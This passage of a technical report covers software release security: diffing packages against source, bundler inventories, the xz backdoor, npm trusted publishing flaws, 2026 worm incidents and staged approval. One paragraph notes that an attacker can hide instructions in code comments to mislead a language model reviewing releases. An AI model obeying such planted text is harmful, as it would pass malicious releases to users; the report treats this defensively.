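| `package.json` | Changed | New version number |
| `cli.js` | Changed | New features, but also Faults B, C and D |
| `cli.js.map` | Added | None, so the reviewer should stop the release |

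A comparison with the source takes more work, because the build creates files that the repository doesn't have. Even `cli.js` would count as an added file. For packages that ship their source more or less as written, Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, describe a method that combines both comparisons. Their program, Depdive, finds the commits behind two successive releases and calculates:

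phantom lines = D_P − D_R

D_P is the set of lines that changed between the two published packages, and D_R is the set that changed between the two commits. If the developers changed 40 lines of source, and the published files differ by those 40 lines and one more, the extra line is a phantom line. It is in D_P but not in D_R, so something other than the recorded source changes put it there. A phantom file is one that the package contains and the repository doesn't.

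### How diffoscope finds a difference

The standard tool for comparing two builds is diffoscope, which Debian's developers started and the Reproducible Builds project now maintains. According to its Debian manual page, it unpacks nested archives, converts many binary formats into readable text, and compares the results. An npm tarball is a tar archive inside a gzip file, so diffoscope opens both layers to reach `cli.js`. It also handles ZIP files, the format Python wheels use.

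For the two builds in the previous section, diffoscope can therefore point to the attacker's line among the nine million characters of `cli.js`.

A release script can read diffoscope's exit code, which is 0 if the inputs are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong. The script should stop the release for both 1 and 2. If it stops only for 1, a crash in diffoscope will let the package through.

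A diffoscope report can also be incomplete. In version 161, from 2020, diffoscope printed at most 1,024 lines for each block of differences unless the user raised the limit. An attacker could hide a change behind a long run of harmless ones, and a reviewer might not notice that the report had ended early. Arch Linux's *diffoscope* (2026) shows that the program had reached version 318 by May, so a lab should check the limits in the version it uses. The lab should also be careful with options that exclude files or mask text. Masking version numbers is useful, but a mask that matches too much will hide real changes.

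### Why a plain diff fails on bundled code

A diff lists the lines that differ between two files. Diffs of ordinary source code are often short. In Imtiaz and Williams' sample of popular packages, the median update changed 51 lines.

Bundled code is much harder to compare across releases. A minifier may put a large part of the program on a single line, so that one changed character marks the whole line as different. A formatter can fix this by giving each statement its own line, but it can't undo the renaming. In a simplified example, suppose the minifier hands out short names in order, and version 3.2.0 adds one function at the top of the program:

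| Name in the source | Short name in 3.1.0 | Short name in 3.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| `loadTheme` | Not present | `a` |
| `readFile` | `a` | `b` |
| `askUser` | `b` | `c` |

The statement `if(b())a(p)` in the old release becomes `if(c())b(p)` in the new one, although the developers didn't change it. In a large program, one new function can change thousands of lines this way. A new import can also change the order in which the bundler writes out the modules, which moves unchanged code. A reviewer then has to look for a real change among thousands of differences that are only in names or position.

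A lab can avoid much of this by building both versions a second time without minification and comparing those copies. Bun has separate settings for shortening names, removing whitespace and simplifying code. It shortens names by default when the program will run on Bun, so the team may need to turn that setting off. The diff is much easier to read, but it compares files that the lab won't publish. If a compromised minifier adds the attacker's line, the unminified copy won't contain it.

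### Checking which modules entered the bundle

The lab can also do a simpler check for source files that went into the bundle but should have been left out. Many bundlers can produce a list of the files they used.

With its `metafile` option on, Bun lists every source file it bundled and how many bytes each contributed to each output file, according to Bun's *BuildOutput.metafile*. Deno's *interface Metafile* documents the same kind of record for esbuild. Rollup's *JavaScript API* describes a more detailed record, which gives each module's original length, its length after the bundler removed unused code, and the names of the functions and values the bundler removed or kept. The records in webpack's *Stats Data* also give the reason for including each module, down to the line of code that imported it. Rspack's *stats json* also lists output files and modules. Rolldown has an equivalent plugin,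 which is experimental and may change, according to Rolldown's *Bundle Analyzer Plugin*.

Suppose the unannounced feature in Fault C is in `src/kestrel/agent.ts`. The lab keeps a list of modules cleared for release, and its release script does the following:

1. Build the program with the inventory turned on.
2. List every module that contributed at least one byte to a file in the package. Call this set *M*.
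3. Load the list of cleared modules from the reviewed repository. Call this set *C*.
4. Stop the release if *M* − *C* is not empty.

With the feature flag off, the bundler removes the module. In 3.2.0 the flag was on, so the inventory shows about 30 KB from `src/kestrel/agent.ts`. That file is not in *C*, so the release stops. Unlike the scan for marker strings, this check doesn't rely on anyone having marked the module, because a new file is uncleared until somebody adds it to the list.

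The same check should work for confidential prompts that developers keep in separate text files and import into the program, because a file called `prompts/internal.txt` would be easy to spot in an inventory. A lab should confirm with a trial build that its bundler lists imported text files.

The list of cleared modules may be long. Claude Code's leaked source had about 1,900 files, and a bundle also contains modules from outside libraries. But the list changes little from one release to the next, so reviewers only need to check the additions. The lab can clear a particular version of an outside library as a whole. Clearing a whole folder of its own code is riskier, because anyone can then add a confidential module to that folder without a review.

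An inventory lists only files, so it misses an unannounced feature whose code is inside a cleared module. Rollup's record could reveal the feature by showing a function that the previous build removed and this one kept. With Bun or esbuild, the only clue would be an increase in the module's size. Keeping unannounced features in their own files is safer.

The inventory also does little about the other three faults. The bundler writes the token into a module that the lab has already cleared, and the inventory doesn't list source maps because they are outputs of the build rather than modules. The attacker's line is also missing if a tool adds it after bundling. The script can partly make up for this by comparing the size of `cli.js` with the size the bundler recorded, provided no legitimate step changes the file in between. But a compromised bundler could write a false inventory, so this control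 is better suited to catching accidents than attacks.

The inventory can itself cause a leak. It contains the names of internal files, and webpack's version can include the full source of each module. Rolldown's plugin writes its report to the `dist` folder by default, so a `files` entry for `dist` would include it in the package. The build should write the inventory outside the folders that go into the package.

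### How often packages differ from their repositories

Even a crude comparison can sometimes expose an attack. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) reports that developers noticed a malicious release of the Python package ctx because the package's repository had not changed for years.

Harmless differences are very common. Imtiaz and Williams used 2021 data to run Depdive on the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. The tool could analyse 24,944 of these updates.

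| Registry | Updates analysed | With phantom files | With phantom lines | With either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 6,326 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| npm | 7,178 | 34.7% | 24.1% | 44.3% |
| PyPI | 6,089 | 34.3% | 7.7% | 38.5% |
| RubyGems | 5,351 | 6.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| All | 24,944 | 20.1% | 9.9% | 24.9% |

Most of the phantom files on npm seem to be ordinary build output. About 89% had JavaScript-related file types, such as minified code, type definitions and source maps. On PyPI, 46% were C and C++ header files, which are mostly machine-generated. Phantom lines were usually few, with a median of two added lines in one file. On npm, nearly all the affected updates had them in `package.json`.

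Some phantom files looked like mistakes. The researchers found log files and local settings that developers had told Git to ignore but that still went into the package. Of the 881 packages with phantom files, 461 had them in only some of their updates, and the researchers presume that some of these were accidents. A new file unlike any in earlier releases deserves a closer look, which is another reason to compare a package with its previous release.

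Depdive failed on 26.4% of the selected updates, mostly because the repository had no tag for the version. It also matches files by path, so a file that the build moves to another folder can look like a phantom. *PyRadar* (2024) instead hashes every file in the package and searches the repository's entire history for each hash. This finds moved files, but it raises false alarms if the search leaves out submodules, which are other repositories that a project includes by reference. A lab should have fewer of these problems with its own packages.

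### Code that exists only during the build

Comparing a rebuilt package with the original is a fair test only if both were built from the same source. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2026) examines whether this is true for Java packages.

Researchers studied 2,714 pairs of packages. In each pair, the original developers had built one package and published it on Maven Central, the main Java registry, while Google or Oracle had independently built the other. The researchers compared the source archives that came with the packages, ignoring comments and formatting, and found differences in 268 records, which involved 85 releases of 28 packages.

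Rebuilding from the wrong commit explained only three of the 28 packages, although it had been the suspected cause. In one of the three, the MariaDB database connector, the developers' package contained code from a later commit than the one they had tagged. In the other 25, the main cause was code generated during the build. Twelve of those 25 belong to one project, Jersey, and share a code generator, so there are fewer separate causes than packages.

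Some differences were trivial. One build of the networking library Netty recorded its commit as `5f56a03`, and another recorded the same commit as `5f56a03bcb`. Others were potentially more serious. When the researchers built the template library ST4 ten times, its parser generator put some checks in a different order from one build to another, which could change what the program does if the checks have side effects.

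For 23 of the 28 packages, at least one Java source file was missing from the repository. The researchers chose packages whose sources already disagreed, so this rate can't be generalized to other packages. But it shows that comparing an artifact with its source is limited, because nobody can review a generated file in the repository if it exists only during the build, and a compromised generator could put malicious code in it.

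Dietrich and Hassanshahi propose labelling generated code with the name, version and settings of its generator, so that security tools can treat it separately. A lab could also save the generated files from each release and compare them with those from the previous release. If the generator gives consistent results, the lab could also compare them with files generated on a second machine.

### The xz backdoor

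The best-known case of a release that differed from its repository is xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. In early 2024, an attacker using the name Jia Tan, who had spent about two years gaining the project's trust, released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a backdoor.

The attacker split the backdoor into two parts. The harmful program was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files for xz. The build script that activated it, a malicious version of `build-to-host.m4`, was only in the release archives. When a distribution built its package from one of these archives, the script extracted the hidden program and added it to xz's library. On some systems the remote login server loads that library, so the attacker could have used the backdoor to run commands on those systems.

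A comparison with the repository would have listed the script as an added file. However, such archives normally contain many generated build scripts that the repository lacks, and the malicious one had the name of a real, harmless script. A reviewer would have had to read it closely or compare it with the original. The comparison would not have flagged the test files, since they were identical in both places.

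Rebuilding from the same archive would not have helped either, because each build would have run the same script. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual.

### How much a reviewer will notice

Reviewing unexplained differences takes a lot of time. In Solarin and colleagues' study of rebuilt packages, discussed in the previous section, two of the researchers independently examined 48 packages that did not match exactly. They read each package's diffoscope report and traced the cause through the source and the release workflow, which took 30 to 60 minutes per package. At that rate, checking the programs for Claude Code's eight platforms would take four to eight hours per release, and Anthropic releases a new version nearly every day. A lab's own engineers should be faster, since they know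 the build and the eight programs presumably share most of their source.

Comparing a package with its source also assumes that somebody reviewed the source. Imtiaz and Williams found that only 11.0% of updates consisted entirely of reviewed code, and that 36.5% contained no reviewed code. They counted a change as reviewed even if the only evidence was that a second person had merged it. They studied open-source packages, many with only a few maintainers, and the figures may be too low for npm projects that compile their code. A lab can require a review for every change, but it should check that the release commit contains no unreviewed changes.

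Anthropic's plan to have Claude check releases is appealing partly because language models can read far more code than people can. For their larger sample, Solarin and colleagues had a second agent review each of the coding agent's conclusions. A lab could do the same. It could also adopt their test for explanations and let a model clear a difference only after reproducing it from a known cause.

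The study does not show how often the people or the agent would miss a harmful line, because the researchers were explaining differences they already knew about and did not plant any faults. The ctx and xz cases are not very encouraging about human reviewers, since people discovered both by noticing something odd about the release or the running program rather than a suspicious line in a diff.

A model will probably do better with a short, specific task than with nine million characters of minified code. The lab could give it the unminified diff, a list of new modules and a list of features due to launch. Without the list of features, the model can't reliably identify a well-written module as one that is supposed to be secret. Rolldown's plugin can already produce a report for language models, but the report is meant to help them make bundles smaller.

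The model should be able to stop a release but not to overrule another check. If the manifest check finds `cli.js.map`, that check should still fail even if the model classifies the file as harmless. An attacker can hide instructions to the model in a comment or a string, because the model has to read that text to judge it, and this rule limits the damage such instructions can do.

Before relying on a model or a person, a lab can measure how well they do by planting faults in trial releases. If a reviewer catches all *n* planted faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as *p*, at 95% confidence, where:

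(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 planted faults could still miss about 14% of such faults. The lab would need 60 successes in a row to bring that down to about 5%, and 300 to reach 1%. The planted faults also have to differ, since 60 copies of the same mistake would mostly test whether the reviewer can recognise that one. The trials should include clean releases too, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted fault.

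## Signed build records and compromised pipelines

Rebuilding a package or comparing it with its source requires knowing which commit the lab built it from. A provenance attestation is a signed record that includes the commit, and trusted publishing limits which workflow can upload the package. Neither checks the package's contents. In 2026, attackers published several malicious npm releases through the projects' own workflows, with valid attestations.

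### How trusted publishing works

A thief who copied a stored npm token could use it from any computer until someone revoked it. Trusted publishing avoids this with OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. On npm with GitHub Actions, it works like this:

1. In the package's settings, the owner registers a GitHub organisation, a repository and the filename of the release workflow. The owner can also name an environment, a GitHub feature that sets extra conditions for a job.
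2. When the workflow runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub issues one only if the workflow has the permission `id-token: write`.
3. The token lists the repository, branch, commit and workflow of that run, and GitHub signs it.
4. npm's software on the build machine sends the token to the registry, which verifies GitHub's signature and compares the details with the owner's settings.
5. If they match, the registry returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
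6. The workflow uploads the package with that credential.

Datadog Security Labs describes the owner's settings as a policy on "who is allowed to publish what and from where".

A stolen credential is therefore useless soon after the release. But an attacker who can run code inside the workflow can request an identity token and publish immediately, without stealing a credential.

Older publishing methods keep working after a package switches to trusted publishing. npm accepts tokens until the owner selects a setting that disallows them, and its guide recommends revoking any that are no longer needed. With that setting on, a maintainer can still publish by hand with two-factor authentication.

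### What an attestation contains

When a workflow publishes with provenance, npm's software computes the tarball's hash and puts it in a record with details of the source and the build. It then signs the record through Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore checks the workflow's identity token, issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and adds the signature to a public log. Nobody has to guard a permanent signing key. In simplified form:

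attestation = sign(hash of artifact, source revision, workflow, build service)

For example-agent 3.2.0, the record might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Artifact | example-agent 3.2.0 and the hash of its tarball |
| Source | The lab's repository, the tag `v3.2.0` and the commit's identifier |
| Workflow | `release.yml` |
| Build service | GitHub Actions, with a link to the run |

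Anyone using a signed build record has to check that its signature is valid, that the hash matches the file, and that the repository, branch and workflow are the expected ones. A program can do the first two checks for any package, but it can do the third only after someone has written down what to expect.

Since npm does not generate attestations for packages built from private repositories, a closed-source lab would have to create its own and check them before uploading a package. It should also keep them out of Sigstore's public log, which would reveal the repository and workflow names. The lab's second build machine can still read which commit to use from a private attestation, although Solarin and colleagues found that attestations did little to help outsiders rebuild packages.

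### The SLSA build levels

A signed record is only as trustworthy as the system that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard that grades that trustworthiness. Its build levels run from 0 to 3, and each includes the requirements of the one below.

| Level | What it requires | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A consistent build process and a provenance record, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit |
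| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the package or record after the build |
| 3 | A hardened service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Interference by other builds, and forgery by the build itself |

If the compromised tool in Fault D got onto the build machine during an earlier build, Level 3 would help, because it requires that one build not be able to alter the environment of the next. But if the workflow downloads the compromised tool for every build, the attacker's line is part of the build itself, and a Level 3 service will sign an accurate record of it.

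An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level, which required that two people review every change and that builds run without network access. The current build levels require neither. They also don't restrict what a package may disclose, so a release with a full source map can reach Level 3.

### Malicious releases with valid attestations

On 28 August 2026 an attacker published ten malicious versions of `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, an npm package with about 671,000 downloads a month. Kennedy (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen*, describes the malware as a worm, which stole cloud credentials and spread by republishing itself in other packages.

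According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, the attacker stole no npm credentials. Three faults in the project's release workflow were harmful together: any GitHub user could start it, it ran code supplied by that user, and it had permission to publish while doing so. npm received a genuine identity token from the registered workflow and accepted the releases. JFrog's *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* points out that the provenance was real but showed only that the job had run in that repository, "not that the job was clean".

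Earlier that month, another attacker had got malicious code into the source of the project behind keyv, a data storage library, and related packages. Raj (2026) reports that a commit to the main branch added the malware, a worm, and that the project's usual pipeline then published it with valid signatures and provenance. Together, the affected packages normally get about 515 million downloads a week, though that figure does not count installs of the malicious versions. The worm then spread to hundreds of other packages, which the attacker published with stolen tokens. Those releases typically lacked provenance, which could have been a warning sign for packages whose earlier releases had it.

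In a third case, described in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages shipped a worm that stole credentials. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attacker published from a temporary branch without touching main. npm accepted the releases because it checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch it was on. The attestations correctly named the temporary branch, which was a useful clue, but nobody checked them.

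| Packages | Source of the malicious code | What the attestation showed | A check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| openapi-react-query-codegen | An outsider's code | The project's repository and workflow | Comparing the package with the project's source |
| keyv and related packages | A commit to the main branch | A commit to the main branch | Reviewing the commit, or comparing the package with the previous release |
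| Red Hat's packages | A temporary branch | The temporary branch | Requiring the expected branch |

A lab could automate the check in the last row with a few lines of code. The other two cases needed someone to examine the code. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) made a similar point about signing in general, writing that a compromised build system will "merrily sign the compromised packages as well".

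### The naming flaw in npm's trusted publishing

In the incidents above, npm correctly identified the workflow that published each package, but researchers at Bloom Security found a flaw that could make npm trust the wrong repository. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, Zorz (2026) reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads.

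npm identified the trusted repository by its name. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number, which stays the same if the owner renames or transfers it, and includes that number in the identity token. npm did not check it. When an owner abandoned a repository name, someone else could sometimes claim the name and inherit the permission to publish. Bloom confirmed this on a package and repositories of its own.

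A release published this way also had a valid attestation. The attestation named the attacker's repository, which had the name the maintainer had registered, so a user who checked only the name would have found nothing wrong.

The flaw affected a package that used trusted publishing only if the registered repository had never published a version of that package to npm, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). GitHub also permanently retires the names of some popular repositories, and Bloom left those out of its count.

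Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the owner publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

Cloud providers can also trust a GitHub workflow by its repository's name. GitHub (2026) therefore changed the field that cloud accounts commonly check so that it permanently identifies the original repository. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 18 June 2026 use the new format automatically. Others use it only if their owners opt in, so a lab with older repositories should check which format its cloud accounts rely on.

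### What a compromised pipeline can disclose

A release pipeline has to read a company's private source code and often holds credentials for cloud services and code signing. An attacker who gets into it may be able to take far more than any single package would reveal. GitHub has observed that recent attacks on open-source projects focus on stealing secrets and often begin with a compromised workflow.

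In spring 2026, a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library. OpenAI had to replace the signing certificates for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and its browser Atlas, according to the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland. OpenAI traced the exposure to two settings. The workflow referred to a component by a label that could move to a new version, instead of by a fixed commit, and it set no minimum age for newly published packages.

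The French AI company Mistral had a more serious incident in May 2026, when a worm got into TanStack, a third-party software package. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) describes how the attack led to malicious versions of Mistral's SDKs. Nine versions appeared on npm and one on PyPI, all available for roughly three hours. The npm versions did not work because they referred to a file that did not exist. The PyPI version worked, and it stole credentials from Linux computers when a program loaded the SDK.

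Mistral's investigation found that the attack involved a developer's device, and the advisory reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". But a hacking group called TeamPCP then offered Mistral's internal code for sale. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group wanted about $25,000 for 450 repositories, which totaled about 5 GB and included code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models. The group threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought it.

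According to the security vendor GajShield, Mistral confirmed that attackers had compromised a system it used to manage its code, but denied that they had reached its hosted services, the user data it manages or its research and testing environments. This can be consistent with the advisory if "infrastructure" there means the systems that run Mistral's services. Mistral did not confirm what the attackers took, so the collection's reported size and contents rest on the sellers' claims. It also isn't clear exactly how the attackers got from the worm to the code. They likely used credentials stolen from the developer's device, since these worms steal credentials.

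On 17 September someone advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on sale looked a lot like the code from May. The seller may therefore have had real Mistral code even if nobody had broken in again.

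The Claude Code source map exposed one client program, while the Mistral sellers claimed to have hundreds of repositories, including training code. Checks on a finished package would not have prevented the Mistral leak, because the code did not get out in a package.

A company may not notice this kind of theft for months. The security company CrowdSec (2026) learned on 16 September that its private source code had leaked in May. The leak included the token its build pipeline used. If a leak is in a published package, the lab can at least download its own release and inspect it.

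### Protecting the pipeline

The workflow in the openapi-react-query-codegen attack ran untrusted code while it had permission to publish. Many ordinary workflows have a milder form of the same problem. In npm's sample workflow, as of September 2025, a single job ran every step with `id-token: write` permission. A malicious library installed by that job can request an identity token during installation or testing.

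A lab can avoid this by splitting the release into three jobs on separate machines:

1. **Build.** This job fetches the commit, installs the libraries, builds the program and packs the tarball. It has no permission to publish.
2. **Check.** This job unpacks the tarball, runs the manifest check, the scans and the comparisons, and records the tarball's hash. It doesn't run any of the program's code.
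3. **Publish.** This job confirms the hash and uploads the tarball. It alone has `id-token: write`, and it installs no libraries and runs no project scripts.

With this arrangement, a malicious library in the build job can't publish anything directly, but it can still alter the tarball, and the third job will upload it if the checks miss the change. So the lab also has to control what goes into the build. It can pin libraries and workflow components to exact versions and wait a few days before adopting new ones, which gives others time to discover malware. npm 12 also disables libraries' installation scripts by default, according to InfoQ.

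The lab should also restrict who can start a release and from which branch. In the Red Hat case, the optional environment setting could have helped, because GitHub can limit an environment to protected branches. According to GitHub, npm accepts a release that matches any one of a package's trusted publishing configurations, so one careless configuration undermines the strict ones. The lab should delete any configuration it no longer uses.

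Each job should be able to read only what it needs. If the build job for a coding agent can access only that agent's repository, an attacker who takes over the job can steal the agent's source but not the training code. If the job needs a token to download private libraries, npm recommends a read-only one.

GitHub's security engineers call removing long-lived credentials the most effective single step for preventing theft from a pipeline, according to InfoQ's summary of Ose and Steindler's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026). LiteLLM's forgotten key, for example, still worked after 136 days. Tokens that bypass two-factor authentication are among the riskier credentials, and npm aims to end direct publication with them in January 2027, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026).

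Short-lived credentials don't stop someone who has stolen a developer's GitHub login and can start the workflow or change the code it builds. A stolen account gives an outsider the same access as an employee. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) therefore covers release approvals and revocation as well as trusted publishing.

Each build should run on a fresh machine that the build service deletes afterwards, so that malware can't persist there until the next release. But build services often cache downloaded libraries between runs, and if an attacker can alter the cached copy, the next fresh machine will load it. GitHub now makes its cache read-only for workflows that untrusted users can trigger. A lab could go further and build releases without a cache, though its builds would be slower.

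Even a disposable machine holds secrets during the build, and malware can send them out in seconds. The lab can block connections from the build machine to any server that the build doesn't need. GitHub is testing a firewall for its build machines, but so far the firewall only logs outgoing traffic.

### The attestation for example-agent 3.2.0

If the lab creates its own attestation for example-agent 3.2.0 and checks the signature, hash, repository, tag and workflow, everything will match despite the four faults.

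| Fault | Is the attestation valid? | Would its contents reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A: source map | Yes | No, the hash covers the whole tarball, including the map |
| B: cloud token | Yes | No, the token is part of the file that the lab hashed |
| C: unannounced module | Yes | Only if the record includes build settings and someone checks the flag |
| D: attacker's line | Yes | No, the correct workflow built the file with a compromised tool |

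For Fault C, the lab could record the feature flags that each build used and have the release gate compare them with an approved list. This would stop 3.2.0, but only because someone had decided in advance which features could ship.

Requiring an attestation can still indirectly help prevent accidental disclosure, because it forces every release through the workflow that contains the manifest check and the scans. If an employee builds the package on a laptop, it won't have an attestation from that workflow, so a gate that requires one will reject it. The lab has to enforce this before the upload, because npm does not require an attestation, and an employee who can publish by hand can skip the lab's gate.

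## Approval by someone other than the builder

Separation of duties means splitting a risky task so that nobody can complete it alone. A lab can use it to keep any one employee from skipping its checks. For a software release, one person or system builds the package and someone else decides whether to publish it.

In 2026, both npm and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, added a holding area where a new version waits for a person to approve it. But npm doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the builder, so a lab has to add that rule itself.

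### What makes a second check independent

A check can be independent of the build in four ways, each of which protects against a different failure.

| What differs | In practice | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The approver neither wrote the change nor started the release | Nobody questions the author's wrong assumption |
| Credentials | The build workflow can't use the approver's login | An attacker who takes over the workflow approves the release too |
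| Machine | The approver inspects the package on a separate computer | A compromised build machine shows the approver a clean file list |
| Evidence | The approver unpacks the finished file instead of reading the builder's summary | A summary that omits a file misleads everyone who reads it |

*Staged publishing for supply-chain security* (Best, 2026) describes a process that is independent in three of these ways. Best maintains nuqs, a JavaScript library with more than three million downloads a week, and planned for attackers taking over GitHub itself. A GitHub workflow builds the package and uploads it to npm's holding area. Best then rebuilds it from the same commit on another computer and compares the SHA-512 hash with the one npm gives for the waiting file. If the hashes match, Best approves the release with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as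 a code from a phone, besides the usual login.

The credentials, machine and evidence are all separate from the build's, but one person can still start a release and approve it. This setup works well against a hijacked workflow but, like any rebuild, would miss Fault A. To catch accidental disclosure, a second person has to inspect the package's contents and judge whether they should be public.

### How much a second reviewer adds

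Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty releases. Out of 1,000, the first passes 100. If the second judges those 100 independently, 10 get through, so together they miss 1%.

Now suppose the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half the time, perhaps because a colleague's approval is already on the screen. Of the 100 releases that the first reviewer wrongly passed, the second passes 50 by copying and misses another 5 of the remaining 50. That makes 55 out of 1,000, or 5.5%. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of faults and the second copies a share *c* of verdicts:

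joint miss rate = m × (c + (1 − c) × m)

| How often the second reviewer copies | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Never | 1% |
| 10% of the time | 1.9% |
| 25% | 3.25% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| Always | 10% |

If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's verdict one time in ten, the number of faults that get through nearly doubles. The simplest remedy is to hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded their own.

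A lab can measure how often a second reviewer copies a colleague's approval by planting faults in trial releases and attaching the colleague's approval to some of those releases. If the reviewer misses 10% of the faults without the approval and 55% with it, the copying rate is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 50%.

Reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same faults. Suppose one fault in ten is hidden inside `cli.js`, and both reviewers look only at the list of files. Both miss that tenth and catch the rest, so the second reviewer adds nothing. If one of them searched the contents of `cli.js`, that reviewer might miss a different tenth, and together they could catch everything. A lab therefore gains more from a second reviewer who examines different evidence than from one who reads the same list again. The same probably applies to language models, since two runs of one model on the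 same diff are likely to miss many of the same faults.

### Approving one exact file

Suppose a reviewer inspects example-agent 3.2.0 at noon and writes "3.2.0 approved" in the team's chat. At one o'clock a colleague fixes a typo and rebuilds the package, now with source maps on. The new tarball is also version 3.2.0, so the approval seems to cover it.

An approval should therefore name the tarball's hash as well as its version:

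1. The checking machine computes the tarball's SHA-512 hash and puts it at the top of its report.
2. The workflow uploads that tarball to the holding area.
3. The approver downloads the waiting file on another computer, computes its hash and compares it with the report.
4. The approver reads the report, inspects the contents and approves that upload.
5. After publication, a script confirms that the registry's hash is the same.

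The colleague's new tarball would fail at step 3.

npm makes it fairly hard to swap a file during this process. Best found that npm refuses a second upload of a version that is already waiting. Someone has to reject the waiting upload, using 2FA, before the workflow can upload another. That could still happen between the inspection and the approval, so the approver should check the hash again just before approving. npm's approval page shows a SHA-1 hash, an older type for which researchers have managed to create different files with the same value. The SHA-512 hash is safer.

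### How npm's staged publishing works

npm's staged publishing has been generally available since May 2026. According to npm's guide, a release goes through three steps:

1. **Stage.** The workflow runs `npm stage publish`, which uploads the package to the holding area. This needs no 2FA, so it can run unattended.
2. **Inspect.** A maintainer views the waiting version on npm's website or downloads the tarball with `npm stage download`.
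3. **Approve or reject.** The maintainer confirms the decision with 2FA. Approval publishes the package, and rejection deletes the upload.

For accidental disclosure, the main advantage of approval before release is that the lab can still undo its mistake. If a reviewer finds `cli.js.map` in the staged package, the lab can reject the package, fix the build and stage it again as version 3.2.0. The file has left the lab's systems, but only people with access to the package can download it.

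A lab can limit a trusted publishing configuration to staging. npm then refuses a direct `npm publish` from the configured workflow, and the workflow's short-lived credentials can't approve anything. An attacker who took over the workflow, as in the openapi-react-query-codegen case, could stage malware but not release it. GitHub says new configurations allow only staging unless the owner also permits direct publishing. The lab should also check its older configurations.

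npm does not require the approver to be a different person from the one who staged the release. The approver needs publish access to the package and 2FA, and a developer who stages a version from a laptop usually has both. A lab can add the missing rule by giving npm publish access only to a few approvers who can't start the release workflow or change the code. Developers then start releases through the workflow but have no npm login with which to approve them.

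According to npm's command reference, maintainers can still publish in the ordinary way while other versions are waiting for approval, so an approver with a laptop and a phone can build a package and publish it without the holding area. The reference also warns that staged publishing does not by itself make an account more secure. The lab can keep the group of approvers small and have a script raise an alarm whenever a public version's hash is missing from the approved list. The alarm comes after the release, but it may cut the exposure from hours to minutes.

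An attacker might also try to change who can approve a release. Until this summer, an attacker with a stolen token that had permission to bypass 2FA could add a maintainer to a package or change its trusted publishing settings. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced that both actions now require a person to complete a 2FA challenge.

Around January 2027, npm plans to stop letting granular access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication publish packages directly, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*. The tokens will then only be able to read private packages and stage new versions. This removes one way to publish without anyone present, but trusted publishing will still allow it for any lab that permits direct publication from its workflow.

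When someone stages the first version of a new package, npm immediately publishes an empty-looking placeholder, version `0.0.0-stage`, under the package's name. The contents stay hidden, but anyone can see the name. Staging a package called `example-agent-kestrel` would therefore reveal the name Kestrel, so a lab should wait to stage a new package until its name can be public.

Dist-tags are labels, such as `latest`, that determine which version users get by default. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) explains that an owner can let a workflow move these labels even if the workflow can otherwise only stage releases. Stage-only tokens can always move them. A hijacked workflow with this permission could send users back to an old version with a known security hole, without anyone's approval. The permission is off by default for workflows, and most labs should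 probably leave it off.

### Approving a hundred versions at once

npm is gradually introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer approve up to 100 versions, each of a different package, with one 2FA challenge. This is useful when a release consists of several packages. For Claude Code's nine npm packages, for example, an approver would otherwise have to complete nine challenges per release.

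The challenge proves that a maintainer was present, but not that they reviewed anything. An approver who spends ten minutes on a batch of 100 versions has six seconds for each, which is enough to read its name and number. Requiring a separate challenge for each package doesn't guarantee a careful review either, but it interrupts the approver each time.

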